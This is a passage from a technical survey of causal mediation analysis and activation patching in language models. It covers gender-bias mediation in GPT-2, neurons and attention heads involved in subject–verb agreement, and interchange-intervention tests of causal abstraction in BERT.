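For this patient, the reverse change withdraws the drug and leaves the aspirin in place. The outcome falls from 1 to 0, a direct effect of −1. Subtracting this from the indirect effect of 0 gives the correct total effect of 1. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the identity reduces to TE = NDE + NIE.

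Robins and Greenland also defined a total indirect effect, which varies the aspirin while the patient is taking the drug. It equals 1 for this patient, and adding it to the pure direct effect always gives the total effect. Confusingly, some later authors call the total indirect effect the natural indirect effect, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl and vary the mediator while keeping the input unchanged.

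### The same effects in a network

To estimate a natural effect in people, statisticians need assumptions. In the simplest case, where nothing else influences both the treatment and the aspirin, or the aspirin and the outcome, Pearl derives:

$$\text{NIE} = \sum_z E(Y \mid x^*, z)\,\big[P(z \mid x) - P(z \mid x^*)\big]$$

This takes the average outcome of untreated patients at each level of aspirin $z$ and weights it by how much the drug changes the proportion of patients at that level. The derivation assumes that a patient's outcome under one treatment is independent of the aspirin they would have taken under the other. No experiment can check this, because nobody can observe both quantities in the same patient.

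With a network, there is nothing to estimate, because a researcher can carry out every run that the definitions compare.

Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse said that", after which GPT-2 predicts "she" more often than "he". They measured the output as a ratio, with the pronoun that goes against the stereotype on top:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

A ratio below 1 follows the stereotype, and a ratio of 1 favours neither pronoun. For a profession with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", "she" goes on top. The intervention on the input replaces the profession with a word of the opposite gender to its stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". For a single neuron, the study needs four runs:

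| Profession word | Neuron's value | Resulting ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | from the same run | $y_{\text{nurse}}$ | baseline |
| man | from the same run | $y_{\text{man}}$ | total |
| man | from the "nurse" run | $y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})}$ | natural direct |
| nurse | from the "man" run | $y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})}$ | natural indirect |

In activation-patching terms, the indirect effect comes from patching a "man" activation into a "nurse" base run, and the direct effect comes from patching in the opposite direction.

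The ratios vary enormously between prompts, so Vig and colleagues divide each change by the baseline:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Without rounding the two ratios first, it is about 93.8.)

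Now suppose that inserting one neuron's "man" value into the "nurse" run raised the ratio from 0.140 to 0.147. These last figures are invented for illustration. The neuron's indirect effect would be 0.147 / 0.140 − 1 = 0.05. The published figures are averages of such effects over many prompts.

### What each patch replaced

In this study, a neuron is one entry of the vector that a layer outputs at the position of the profession word. GPT-2 small has 13 layers, counting the word embeddings as layer 0, and each vector has 768 entries, which gives about 10,000 neurons. Vig and colleagues patched them one at a time and in groups.

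This design guarantees some decline in effect from the first layer to the last in any GPT-2 model that responds to gender. The two prompts differ only in the profession word, so replacing every layer-0 neuron at that position is equivalent to replacing the word and must produce the total effect. The last layer's vector at "nurse" cannot affect the pronoun predicted after "that", because no later attention layer can carry its information to that position.

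The attention experiments used different sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. Here $y$ is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he". The probability of a continuation with several tokens is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

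For each head, Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights from the pronoun to the words of the sentence. A head's output at the pronoun is a weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on word $j$ and $v_j$ is the information that the head takes from that word. Patching the weights gives the first sum below. Later studies usually patch the head's whole output, which gives the second:

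$$\sum_j \alpha_j^{\text{he}}\, v_j^{\text{she}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j^{\text{he}}\, v_j^{\text{he}}$$

GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the two prompts differ only in their last word, so $v_j$ is the same in both runs for every word before the pronoun. The two patches therefore differ only in what the head receives from the pronoun. If the prompts differed earlier in the sentence, the two patches could differ much more.

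### Data and total effects

The professions dataset combines 169 professions with 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because", to make 2,873 prompts. All the professions are single tokens in GPT-2. Crowdworkers had rated how male or female each one is by definition (like "actress") and by stereotype (like "nurse"). To study attention, Vig and colleagues used Winobias (160 development and 130 test examples in a suitable format) and Winogender (44 examples), two existing collections of sentences with ambiguous pronouns.

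They measured total effects in five sizes of GPT-2 and in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.117 |
| Distilled | 82 | 0.118 | 0.081 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117 | 0.249 | 0.103 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 115.9 |
| Large | 774 | 0.751 | 0.364 | 96.9 |
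| Extra-large | 1,558 | 1.049 | 0.342 | 225.2 |

On the professions dataset, the randomly initialized model has a negligible effect, so the trained models must have learned theirs. The conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), concludes that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. This is roughly true on Winobias and Winogender, but on the professions dataset the second-largest of the five trained models has the smallest effect.

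The Winobias and Winogender figures also depend on a filter. Vig and colleagues dropped every example with a negative total effect, then dropped the lowest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias development examples. Without the filter, its total effect falls from 0.249 to 0.115, and the distilled model's falls from 0.118 to 0.012. The drop is proportionally smaller for larger models, from 1.049 to 0.660 for the largest. Filtering makes it easier to see which heads carry an effect, but it exaggerates the size of the effect in typical sentences.

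The longer version of the study also gives separate averages for stereotypically female and stereotypically male professions. In GPT-2 small these are 129.4 and 15.2, a difference Vig and colleagues attribute to narrower stereotypes about women's work. The labels are probably swapped. In four of the five models, the overall average implies that about 82% of the prompts belong to the group labelled female. But the list of professions, excluding those gendered by definition, has 122 stereotypically male entries and only 26 stereotypically female ones, so male professions make up 82% of it.

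### Finding a small set of heads

Most attention heads in GPT-2 small had little indirect effect on Winobias. The few with large effects were mainly in the middle layers, a pattern that did not appear with random weights. In an example sentence, the three strongest heads attended to different words: head 10 in layer 5 to the profession that stereotypically matches the pronoun's gender, head 8 in the same layer to the words just after that profession, and head 6 in layer 4 to the other profession. A year earlier, Jesse Vig had linked head 10 in layer 5 to pronoun resolution by inspecting its attention patterns.

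To find out how many heads account for the effect, one has to patch them in groups. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes more than 700 trillion possible groups of ten. Vig and colleagues therefore used two shortcuts:

- **Top-k** measures every head alone and takes the $k$ heads with the largest indirect effects. For 144 heads this needs 144 measurements.
- **Greedy selection** starts with the best single head, then tests each remaining head together with those already chosen and adds whichever raises the joint effect most. Choosing ten heads takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 measurements.

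Top-k selection ignores interactions between heads, so it can pick two that do the same job. Greedy selection would avoid this because the second head adds nothing once the first is chosen, but it can still miss a pair of heads that work only together. A theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible result if adding a head never lowers the joint effect and each addition helps less as the group grows, but neither condition holds here. Mueller and colleagues write in their survey that these shortcuts do not fully solve the problem of assigning credit to groups.

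Patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six chosen were all in layers 4 and 5. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the share of heads needed was 6% to 8% on Winobias and 4% to 5% on Winogender. Many of the other heads lower the indirect effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net result in which some contributions cancel. The ten heads that match it may therefore not include every head that matters.

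### Neurons and compounding

Even greedy selection was too slow for neurons, so Vig and colleagues used top-k selection, adding neurons in sets of 96. Patching about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, or roughly 400, matched the effect of patching all of them. Of those, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. In all five trained models, effects were largest there and rose slightly again in the middle layers.

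The indirect effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small summed to only 4.0 when each was patched separately, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. This joint effect equals the total effect, because replacing every neuron reproduces the "man" run. The gap was also large in the other sizes, with 6.8 against 130.9 in the distilled model and 2.9 against 225.2 in the largest. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work synergistically. Attention heads seemed to work mostly independently, since the sum of their separate effects on Winobias differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%.

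Part of this contrast comes from the measure, which is a ratio, so separate changes to it multiply. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4%, whatever the others did, their separate effects would sum to 4.0, but their joint effect would be $1.04^{100} - 1$, or about 49.5. The joint effect would be about twelve times the sum even though the neurons did not influence one another. With effects as small as those on Winobias, multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer, so heads would look more independent than neurons even if they were no more independent.

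Compounding of this kind probably doesn't explain everything. In GPT-2 large, the separate effects summed to 2.1. Many small factors with that sum would compound to an effect of only about 7, but the measured effect was 96.9. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages over very different prompts.

Neurons in different layers are also linked, because the residual stream carries each entry forward. Patching entry 50 in one layer therefore also changes entry 50 in the next. Vig and colleagues' plots showed this as vertical stripes, with neurons of the same index having similar effects in successive layers. Adding up single-neuron effects can thus count the same information several times.

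### Why the head effects added up

The direct and indirect effects for attention heads roughly summed to the total effect, both for the strongest heads individually and for all heads together, although this wasn't guaranteed because GPT-2 is far from linear. The joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except the distilled one, which suggests that most of the effect of changing the pronoun passes through the attention weights. The direct effect includes any influence of "he" or "she" alone, such as a lower probability of "was caring" after "he" regardless of the professions in the sentence.

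The longer version of the study proves when this sum is exact. The condition is that patching the mediator must change the output by the same amount whichever pronoun is in the input. With $z$ for the mediator:

$$y_{\text{he}} - y_{\text{he},\,z(\text{she})} = y_{\text{she},\,z(\text{he})} - y_{\text{she}}$$

Statisticians call this a no-interaction condition. Moving the second term to the right-hand side and subtracting $y_{\text{she}}$ from both sides gives:

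$$y_{\text{he}} - y_{\text{she}} = \big(y_{\text{he},\,z(\text{she})} - y_{\text{she}}\big) + \big(y_{\text{she},\,z(\text{he})} - y_{\text{she}}\big)$$

Dividing the three differences by $y_{\text{she}}$ gives the total, direct and indirect effects. The condition fails for the patient who needed both the drug and aspirin, since aspirin cures that patient only if they also take the drug.

To test the condition, Vig and colleagues computed its two sides, divided by the baseline, for every head and every Winobias example. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two sides agreed well on average. The fit explained 78% of the variation, so there could still be real interactions in particular heads and sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later attributed the agreement to the similarity of the prompts, which differ by a single pronoun. For the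 neurons, additivity is not evidence about the model, because patching all of them gives the total effect by definition and leaves a direct effect of zero.

### How far the results reach

A positive total effect in the professions experiment does not necessarily show bias. A model with no bias about nurses would have a ratio of exactly 1 after "The nurse said that". If its ratio after "The man said that" were 13.1, as GPT-2's is, its total effect would be 13.1 − 1 = 12.1. This effect shows that the model distinguishes "man" from "nurse", which any competent model of English should do. The neurons that carry the effect may therefore encode gender in general rather than stereotypes about professions.

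One NeurIPS review of *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020) came close to this objection by complaining that the paper did not define bias or link it to the treatment effect. There is some evidence that stereotypes contribute, because total effects were larger for professions that people rated as more strongly gendered, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. The Winobias measure is less open to the objection, because a model that did not associate either profession with a gender would be unlikely to reinterpret the sentence when "she" became "he".

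The ratio is also very sensitive to small probabilities. If GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 1.0% after "The nurse said that" instead of 3.1%, the total effect would rise from about 94 to 293. Across templates with "man" as the subject, "he" was from 3.0 to 55.4 times as likely as "she". An average of such figures can depend heavily on a few prompts.

Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures. One rescales the two pronoun probabilities to sum to 1 and takes the difference between them. On that scale, changing "nurse" to "man" has an effect of 1.62 out of a possible 2. The general patterns held, and a few heads still stood out, though the effects were less concentrated in absolute terms. The findings about where the effects occur are therefore more reliable than those about their size.

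The study treats gender as binary, as its authors acknowledge. They also replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were much smaller, from 7.5 to 12.5 across four sizes of GPT-2, and in GPT-2 medium the neurons involved were spread over all layers. Vig and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. But "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to a group of people rather than the accountant, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two uses.

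Results from other models were mixed. Like GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet predict text token by token, and they also had a few dominant heads and roughly additive effects. In BERT and two related masked models, the findings depended on how Vig and colleagues scored a continuation of several words. GPT-2 predicts "was" and then "caring", but a masked model can predict "was" with "caring" visible, hidden or absent. Across six scoring methods, BERT-large's total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, and its effects were concentrated in a few heads under only some of the methods. Vig and colleagues still see a general trend towards larger effects in larger models, but their professions results for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, contradict it. The effect was 29.6 in the base version and 1.8 in the large one.

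A NeurIPS reviewer objected that mediation analysis assumes no unmeasured common causes of the mediator and the output, and that residual connections might violate this assumption. This objection is weak here because the researcher sets the mediator directly, and a residual connection is just another route from input to output. Another reviewer's complaint that the prompts are short and simple is harder to answer. The reviewer gave the example "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home", in which several words carry gender associations. Vig and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other languages or other linguistic phenomena.

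They suggested measuring path-specific effects next, to trace an effect along a chosen route through the network instead of through a single component. A more immediate extension was to study grammar instead of stereotypes. In subject–verb agreement, one verb form is correct and the other is wrong, so researchers don't have to decide what an unbiased model would do.

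## Subject–verb agreement: locating a grammatical mechanism

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, so "The key to the cabinets" is followed by "is", not "are". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", will get this wrong. Changing only "key" to "keys" makes "are" correct.

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used subject–verb agreement to test neural networks. They trained a small LSTM on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Its error rate was only 0.83%, but a version given only the common nouns still had an error rate of just 4.2%, because most sentences are easy. The informative sentences contain an attractor, a noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. When the last noun before the verb was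 an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors, it was 17.6%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard sentences.

Later language models did much better. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, describe a 2018 study by Gulordava and colleagues in which next-word LSTMs were highly accurate in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and only slightly less accurate on grammatical but meaningless sentences. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) reviews evidence that people make attraction errors too, sometimes making the verb agree with "cabinets" instead of "key". According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), attractors still lower the accuracy of language models, possibly because the models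 rely on specific patterns rather than a general rule. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model uses a general rule or a good collection of shortcuts, which is one reason to look inside the network.

### Two number units in an LSTM

Giulianelli and colleagues had already used a probe to correct an LSTM's agreement errors. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched for the units responsible for agreement without using a probe. In Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, which has two layers of 650 units, they fixed each unit's activation at zero, one unit at a time. They then measured how often the LSTM still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, using 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

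Two units stood out, both in the second layer. Removing unit 988 did serious damage only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 only when it was plural. Accuracies are in per cent, and guessing gives 50:

| Test sentences | Unit set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
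| the boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 776 | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 776 | 93.9 | 75.3 |

No single unit mattered much when the verb directly followed the subject, or when only "probably" or "most probably" came between them. The LSTM relied on a more distributed code for these sentences. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten other units that encoded the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Setting all ten to zero hurt performance on these sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten units.

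They could also explain how the two long-range units protect their contents. An LSTM unit updates its memory cell $C$ at each word $t$ by the rule

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information, and the forget gate $f_t$ and input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. To carry the number of "boy" past "cars", a unit needs $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0 until the verb arrives. Unit 1150 helps to bring this about. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause, and drops abruptly afterwards. Its connections to both number units are exceptionally strong, and they push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0.

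The singular unit stores a strong value only after a singular subject, so setting it to zero probably leaves it much as a plural subject would. That would explain why zeroing it harms only singular sentences. In a transformer, there is no general reason to expect zero to be meaningful, so a value from a real sentence with the opposite grammatical number is a safer replacement.

### Swapping the subject's number in GPT-2

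Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, made that replacement. Three of the six authors had worked on the gender-bias study, and the method is the same. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, along with Transformer-XL and XLNet, on 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures:

| Structure | Example | Subject next to verb? |
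|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | yes |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | yes |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | no |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | no |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | no |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | no |

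The intervention on the input, called swap-number, replaces the subject with the same noun in the other number. The output measure is again a ratio of two probabilities, with the wrong verb form on top. For singular and plural subjects it is:

$$y(\text{sg}) = \frac{p(\text{plural verb} \mid \text{singular subject})}{p(\text{singular verb} \mid \text{singular subject})}, \qquad y(\text{pl}) = \frac{p(\text{singular verb} \mid \text{plural subject})}{p(\text{plural verb} \mid \text{plural subject})}$$

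Both ratios are below 1 if the model prefers the correct form. Now start from a singular subject and swap it. The plural verb stays on top of the fraction, although it is now the correct form, so the new ratio is the plural subject's ratio turned upside down:

$$y_{\text{swap}} = \frac{p(\text{plural verb} \mid \text{plural subject})}{p(\text{singular verb} \mid \text{plural subject})} = \frac{1}{y(\text{pl})}$$

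The total effect is the relative change from the original ratio:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y(\text{sg})} - 1 = \frac{1}{y(\text{sg}) \times y(\text{pl})} - 1$$

As a made-up example, suppose "are" is one-twentieth as likely as "is" after "The key to the cabinets", and "is" is one-hundredth as likely as "are" after "The keys to the cabinets". Then $y(\text{sg}) = 0.05$ and $y(\text{pl}) = 0.01$. Swapping "key" for "keys" raises the ratio of the probability of "are" to that of "is" from 0.05 to 100, so the total effect is $1/0.0005 - 1 = 1{,}999$. Starting from the plural sentence gives the same total effect.

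A model can have a large total effect and still prefer the wrong verb. A model with $y(\text{sg}) = 2$ and $y(\text{pl}) = 0.00025$ also has a total effect of 1,999, yet it prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets". A general preference for plural verbs multiplies one ratio and divides the other by the same factor, so it cancels in the product. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also report $1/y$ separately for singular and plural subjects. In every structure, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects, whether the attractor was singular or plural. They suggest that plural verbs may be GPT-2's default, since English marks only the third-person singular.

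### How strongly the models prefer the right verb

When the subject and verb were adjacent, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, compared with less than 250 in the gender-bias study. For a single prompt, effects of that size mean the correct verb is roughly 32 to 71 times as likely as the wrong one, as a geometric mean over the singular and plural versions. Effects were close to zero when the weights were random. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, although other studies had found that larger models choose the correct form more often.

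Prepositional phrases and relative clauses reduced the total effect, as expected, but adverbs increased it. Distance alone can't explain the reduction, because "openly and deliberately" and "behind the cars" both put three words between subject and verb. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals an upcoming verb. In their data, adverbs raised the probability of both verb forms, but increased the correct form's probability more.

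### Two profiles across the layers

To find where the effect passes through the network, Finlayson and colleagues measured each neuron's natural indirect effect, using the swapped-subject prompt as the source run. They then averaged the effects of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer.

In GPT-2, the average indirect effects followed two patterns. When the verb came right after the subject, they kept rising towards the last layers. When anything came in between, even a single adverb, they peaked at the word embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns, but in XLNet the effects fell to zero at the top for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL use two distinct mechanisms for agreement and XLNet uses only one.

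Much of this contrast may come from the position of the patch. If Finlayson and colleagues patched at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession word, the effect must again fall to zero at the top layer whenever other words follow the subject, as in "The kids gently". In "The athlete", the subject is the last word, so GPT-2 predicts the verb from that position, and replacing the whole final vector there must produce the total effect. In any model built like GPT-2 that handles agreement, adding an adverb after the subject would change the result at the top layer from the total effect to zero.

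XLNet also fits this explanation. It predicts the missing word at that word's own position rather than at the word before it, so the subject never occupies the predicting position. Finlayson and colleagues instead attribute XLNet's result to its training on many word orders. But they also found that different sentence structures shared fewer neurons in XLNet than in GPT-2, and they acknowledge that a single mechanism would suggest the opposite.

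The architecture does not determine the height or location of the upper-middle peak, which roughly indicates how deep in the network later positions still draw number information from the subject. GPT-2 must treat the two cases differently in one respect, because attention has to carry the subject's number to a later position only if other words follow the subject. The layer profiles do not show whether the model works out number in the same way before that point.

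The evidence that LSTMs encode short- and long-range agreement separately is more direct. When Lakretz and colleagues removed particular units, the model got agreement wrong in hard sentences but still got it right in easy ones.

### Which neurons the structures share

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for a common mechanism by comparing individual neurons. For each structure, they took the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer, then counted how many each pair of structures shared. They compared these counts with a similarity score they built by hand from features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of an attractor. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, the two patterns looked much alike, with similar structures sharing more neurons. This was the best match of any layer, so it overstates how closely the whole network follows linguists' categories.

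In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) extended the experiment to French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They used XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, as well as multilingual BERT and a BERT-style model for each language. They found two layer profiles in every language, including in the BERT models. This counts against a purely positional explanation, because BERT predicts a hidden verb at the verb's own position even when the subject is right next to it. Mueller and colleagues caution that there could be two mechanisms, or a single one whose result the model uses differently depending on the sentence.

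They also checked whether the neurons simply track common word pairs. One control swapped words between pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and another used nouns with typical adjectives, such as "red apple". In English, the 30 strongest neurons for agreement had almost no overlap with the 30 strongest for either control, while different agreement structures shared many. The overlap in agreement neurons across languages was significant in XGLM, though much lower than between structures within one language, and mostly not significant in multilingual BERT.

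In multilingual BERT, the total effect for simple agreement was close to zero, but patching a selected group of neurons gave an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues infer that tests of a model's output underestimate its sensitivity to grammar, because other neurons counteract the selected ones. They may be right, but the selection favours neurons that raise the ratio, so a large joint effect is not surprising.

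### The missing result for attention heads

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the indirect effects of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Positive and negative effects were about equally common for most structures, and their sum was usually near zero, so they may have been noise. One would expect some heads to have clear effects, though, because attention has to carry number from "key" to a later position.

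The choice of what to patch could explain this. Vig and colleagues had patched attention weights rather than the heads' full outputs. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they would have missed most of the relevant change. A head that attends to the subject should attend about equally to "key" and "keys", but the information it retrieves from them differs.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) found heads that affect agreement by patching their whole outputs in models from five families. The prompts, in 29 languages, name a verb, ask for its present tense and supply a pronoun. The locations of the important heads were more similar between two languages that inflect their verbs than between one that does and one that doesn't. English was closer to the inflecting languages in the third-person singular, the only form it marks. These prompts are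 grammar exercises with no attractor, so the same heads need not handle agreement after "The key to the cabinets".

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They forced all four to attend only to the wrong noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". A model that treated "bed" as the subject should prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word. A score of 1 matches the model's preference when the sentence contains only the true subject, and 0 matches its preference when the sentence contains only the wrong noun. The intervention lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still favoured the true subject.

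The drop was also not clearly larger than with four random heads. The random heads had the greater effect in 12.3% of resampled comparisons, too many for the difference to be statistically significant. On a measure based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just low enough to count as significant. The experiment concerns which noun the model treats as the subject, not the choice between "is" and "are", and it used only 48 sentences. Still, it suggests that GPT-2 can get the same information in other ways, and that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to its importance.

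### Mechanisms shared across constructions

English also has agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books") and between reflexive pronouns and their antecedents ("the girl saw herself"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 English phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they identified the 1% of units in each model whose responses differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%. Across 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

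Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Units that responded only to a change of noun or verb overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement. Part of the overlap between kinds of agreement could therefore reflect a response to unexpected words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational because they did not test whether the shared units specifically support agreement.

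In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used activation patching to compare constructions more directly. They studied filler–gap dependencies, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". In Pythia 1B, the same three heads mattered most across seven such constructions. They found no comparable set for words like "any" and "ever", which need a licensing context such as negation.

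When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the three filler–gap heads, the model also became better at subject–verb agreement, but only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. They suggest that these heads track structural relations in general. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the model needs attention to carry the subject's number forward only when the subject and verb are separated. Amplifying heads identified on one construction improved performance on another, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than an overlap between two lists of units.

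Other researchers look for a shared direction in activation space instead of shared heads or neurons. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes an earlier study that found one representation common to seven filler–gap constructions in Pythia 6.9B. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach across languages. They trained a single direction so that copying an activation's value along it between a singular sentence and a plural one changed the verb. A direction trained in one language also worked in others, and worked better the more similar their syntax was.

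A direction chosen by training may fit the training sentences too closely. Kumon and Yanaka found that such directions failed on sentences with new vocabulary and templates, while ordinary patching gave consistent results. Boguraev and colleagues, however, found transfer to verbs outside the training templates. Their method, distributed alignment search, builds on the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, who hypothesized which algorithm a network uses and then tested whether swapping internal values had the predicted effects.

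## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Mediation studies measure how much a component contributes to an output. Atticus Geiger and several co-authors instead asked whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, one that a person could write down in a few lines. They test this with interchange interventions. The researcher performs ordinary activation patching on the network, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the two then give the same answer.

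Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that adds three whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network follows an algorithm that first computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm's intermediate sum is 3 and its answer is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9. Putting that 9 into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores $x+y$ at some location, replacing the base run's activation there with the source run's should make the network output 12 as well.

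Only the network that adds the pair-sum to the last number passes, out of the two small adding networks described earlier. One match could be luck, but if the numbers are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis predicts an exact output for each pair.

Interchange interventions can distinguish activations that have the same importance score. Suppose a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by computing 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 2 = 7, then summing the results. Integrated gradients, which assigns each activation a single importance value, gives both sums a value of 7. But copying in the first sum from a run on 1, 1, 4 and 4 changes the output to 2 + 7 = 9, while copying in the second changes it to 7 + 8 = 15.

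*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher chooses an algorithm first and then looks for its variables in the network.

### Entailment and negation in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) published the first study of this kind, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants". Adding "not" reverses the direction of the implication, so "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". Of the pairs, 1,202 contain "not" and 1,476 don't.

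A BERT model trained on ordinary inference data was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" and only 2.2% of those with it, so it was evidently ignoring the negation. After further training on some of the negated pairs, its accuracy was 90.0% on negated pairs built from other words. A simple algorithm would produce this behaviour:

1. Compare the two words that differ, and store which one implies the other in a variable called lexrel.
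2. If the sentences contain "not", return the opposite of lexrel. Otherwise return lexrel.

To find where BERT might store lexrel, Geiger and colleagues considered the two words that differ and a special token that BERT's classifier reads. These three tokens across 12 layers gave 36 locations. Probes could recover lexrel from all but two of them.

The prediction for interchange interventions is more specific. Copying an activation from an example with the same lexrel should leave the answer unchanged, and copying one from an example with the opposite lexrel should reverse it. For example, suppose the base pair is negated and contains "tree" and "elm", making it an entailment, and the source pair contains "pug" and "dog". The swap should change BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral".

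Trying every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore tried a random sample of pairs at each location and chose the most promising location, the third-layer vector of the differing word in the second sentence. They then made about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

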